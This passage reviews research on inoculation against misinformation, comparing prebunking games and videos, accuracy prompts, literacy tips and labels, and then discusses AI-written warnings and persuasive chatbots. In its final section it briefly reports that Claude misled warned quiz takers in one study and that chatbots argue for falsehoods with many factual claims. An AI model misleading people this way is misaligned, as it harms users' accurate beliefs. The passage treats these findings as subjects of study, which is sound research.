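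Supporters of inoculation responded partly by changing the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether they were right. Players became better at telling misinformation from reliable information, though Seabrooke and colleagues estimated the gain in the main comparison at only 0.06 standard deviations.

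The larger reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using the same kind of method as the critics. Games and videos both made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious overall.

The 33 experiments do not settle the question because they are not independent of one another. Stafford, a psychologist who finds the analysis impressive, points out in the newsletter *Helping people spot misinformation* that they all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are easier to recognize than real ones, combining their results will not correct it. Stafford moved toward thinking that inoculation works but still sees room for doubt, partly because an independent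 2024 experiment by Emma Hoes and others found that prominent interventions reduced false beliefs but increased skepticism.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached the opposite conclusion after pooling the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments. Inoculation made people more likely to call any headline false and did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

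The choice of headlines may explain much of the disagreement. The 2022 video experiments paired each manipulative post with a neutral version that differed mainly in not using the technique, and many of the manipulative posts weren't false. Someone who learns to spot the technique will separate the two kinds almost perfectly. Among real headlines, the techniques don't separate true from false as cleanly. Suppose that 60% of false headlines and 40% of true ones use emotional language, and a reader learns to reject every emotional headline. In a feed with 95 true headlines and 5 false ones, this reader would apply the lesson correctly and still reject 38 true headlines and 3 false ones.

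Experiments by researchers at Cornell and MIT, which used headlines based on true and false content about current events, support this explanation. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but not tell true from false. According to van der Linden and colleagues, combining inoculation with a reminder to think about accuracy improved both skills. That would make sense if inoculation gives people a reason to look more closely and the reminder directs their attention to accuracy.

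### Reminders, labels and literacy tips

Inoculation has simpler alternatives. An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether a headline is true before deciding whether to share it. Media-literacy tips are short lists of advice, such as checking the source. Warning labels mark a particular post as false, or warn more generally that a feed may contain misleading stories. The evidence varies depending on what the researchers measured.

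| Measure | Judging what is true | Sharing intentions or simulated sharing | Real sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation videos and games | Disputed | Small gains in surveys, mixed in simulated feeds | No change found on Twitter, but few people saw the video |
| Accuracy prompts | No clear change | Some gains | Twitter users shared more reliable news sources |
| Literacy tips | Better at spotting false headlines, but perhaps only more suspicious | Some gains | Little direct evidence |
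| "False" tags on posts | Lower belief in tagged posts | Less engagement in a simulated feed | Public notes on X cut later reposts by about half |

In the rival analysis, accuracy prompts changed neither discrimination nor suspicion. Yet in a field experiment that Roozenbeek and colleagues cite in their 2022 paper, prompts led Twitter users to share more links to outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. Both results can be true if prompts don't teach people anything new but get them to use what they already know. Many people can tell that a story is doubtful but share it without thinking about whether it's true. A prompt can't help someone who believes a false story, and it has to reach people shortly before they share.

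In the same analysis, one treatment, paying people for correct answers, helped them tell true news from false without making them more suspicious. Payment can't have taught them anything about the news, so some of their mistakes without it must have come from lack of effort, which a lesson about manipulation techniques doesn't address.

Roozenbeek and colleagues reported a larger effect for the inoculation videos than an earlier trial had found for literacy tips, which improved the detection of false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. The comparison is biased toward the videos, because they were tested on posts written to display the technique, while the tips were tested on real headlines. The rival analysis found that literacy training, like inoculation, mainly made people more inclined to call news false.

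Labels work best when they are specific. McPhedran and colleagues found that "false" tags also reduced engagement with the posts that carried them, though inoculation reduced it more. A general warning about misleading information is riskier. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a 2020 experiment by Katherine Clayton and others in which such a warning lowered belief in true and false headlines alike. But someone has to check a post before it can get a specific label, so the label arrives as late as any other correction and isn't really an advance warning.

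Comparisons between separate experiments are always uncertain because the headlines, participants and questions differ. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many treatments in one large experiment. Lisa Fazio and colleagues ran one with 33,233 Americans, who saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics after one of nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, literacy tips and inoculation. Many of the interventions improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in what people said they would share. So no single psychological mechanism seems essential, and the choice between treatments may depend more on cost and on how many people each can reach. The study did not measure what people posted.

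All these measures change beliefs more easily than willingness to share. Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies of inoculation. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and real information slightly more credible, by 0.20. Their intention to share misinformation did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) criticized the meta-analysis's method in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. But weak effects on sharing also appeared in the studies of the 2022 videos and the simulated feeds, and they fit the earlier evidence that people share stories for reasons other than believing them.

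### Warnings written by AI

Language models are most useful for writing warnings about particular claims. A warning about a rumor has to be ready before the rumor spreads, and a campaign may produce dozens of rumors. Writing speed matters little for a video about emotional language, which can run unchanged for years.

Before the 2024 US presidential vote, Mitchell Linegar and colleagues tested prebunking articles about election rumors, written with the help of a language model. In their experiment with 4,293 registered voters, the articles lowered belief in specific election myths, and the effect was still there a week later. Confidence in the integrity of elections also rose, and the results were similar across party lines. The experiment measured survey answers, so it shows a change in belief but not in what people shared.

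Election rumors suit advance warnings because they are predictable. Stories about dead voters and tampered machines return every election, and a model can adapt an old rebuttal to a new county. A model could also adapt a warning to each state's version of the fake weather alerts that Lead Stories warned about. Nobody could have prepared a specific warning about the Maryborough bridge, though a general warning about fake disaster pictures after earthquakes might have helped.

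Showing warnings to people remains expensive even when writing them costs almost nothing. The Instagram campaign paid $8.25 for every thousand times its advertisement appeared. At that price, showing warnings about 50 different rumors to a million people each would cost about $412,000, and many of those people would scroll past. Warnings also take up people's attention and can reduce their trust. If only 1% of the audience would ever have met a rumor, the other 99% hear it for the first time from the warning. Platforms could reduce both problems by showing a warning only to people whose feeds already contain similar stories, as they could with accuracy prompts.

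### Preparing people for a persuasive chatbot

Inoculation might also protect people from AI that argues for falsehoods, but the existing lessons are poorly suited to this. The videos teach people to notice outrage, scapegoats and personal attacks. Chatbots in the political experiments persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and appeals to moral values worked less well. A calm reply containing 25 claims, nine of them wrong, uses none of the five techniques. A propagandist could also ask a model to rewrite an angry rumor in neutral language, which would remove the signs inoculated readers look for.

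A warning alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent persuasion. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. The quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues had also been warned, and earned money for right answers, but Claude still misled many of them. None of these experiments had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have had some effect.

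Inoculation theory would add a weakened example to the warning, but the advisor experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that experience of a chatbot's mistakes may not be enough for the people who most need protection from it. Once people had learned of the advisor's mistakes, most of those who were sure of a right answer resisted the advisor, but most of those who were unsure still followed it.

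A better lesson would probably teach people facing a flood of plausible claims to pick one that matters, look it up outside the conversation, and doubt the rest if it fails the check. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to get the lesson or not, then having a chatbot argue for a true claim with some people in each group and a false claim with others. Without the true claims, a lesson that made people ignore every chatbot would look like a success, even though it would also stop them from listening to chatbots that correct false beliefs.
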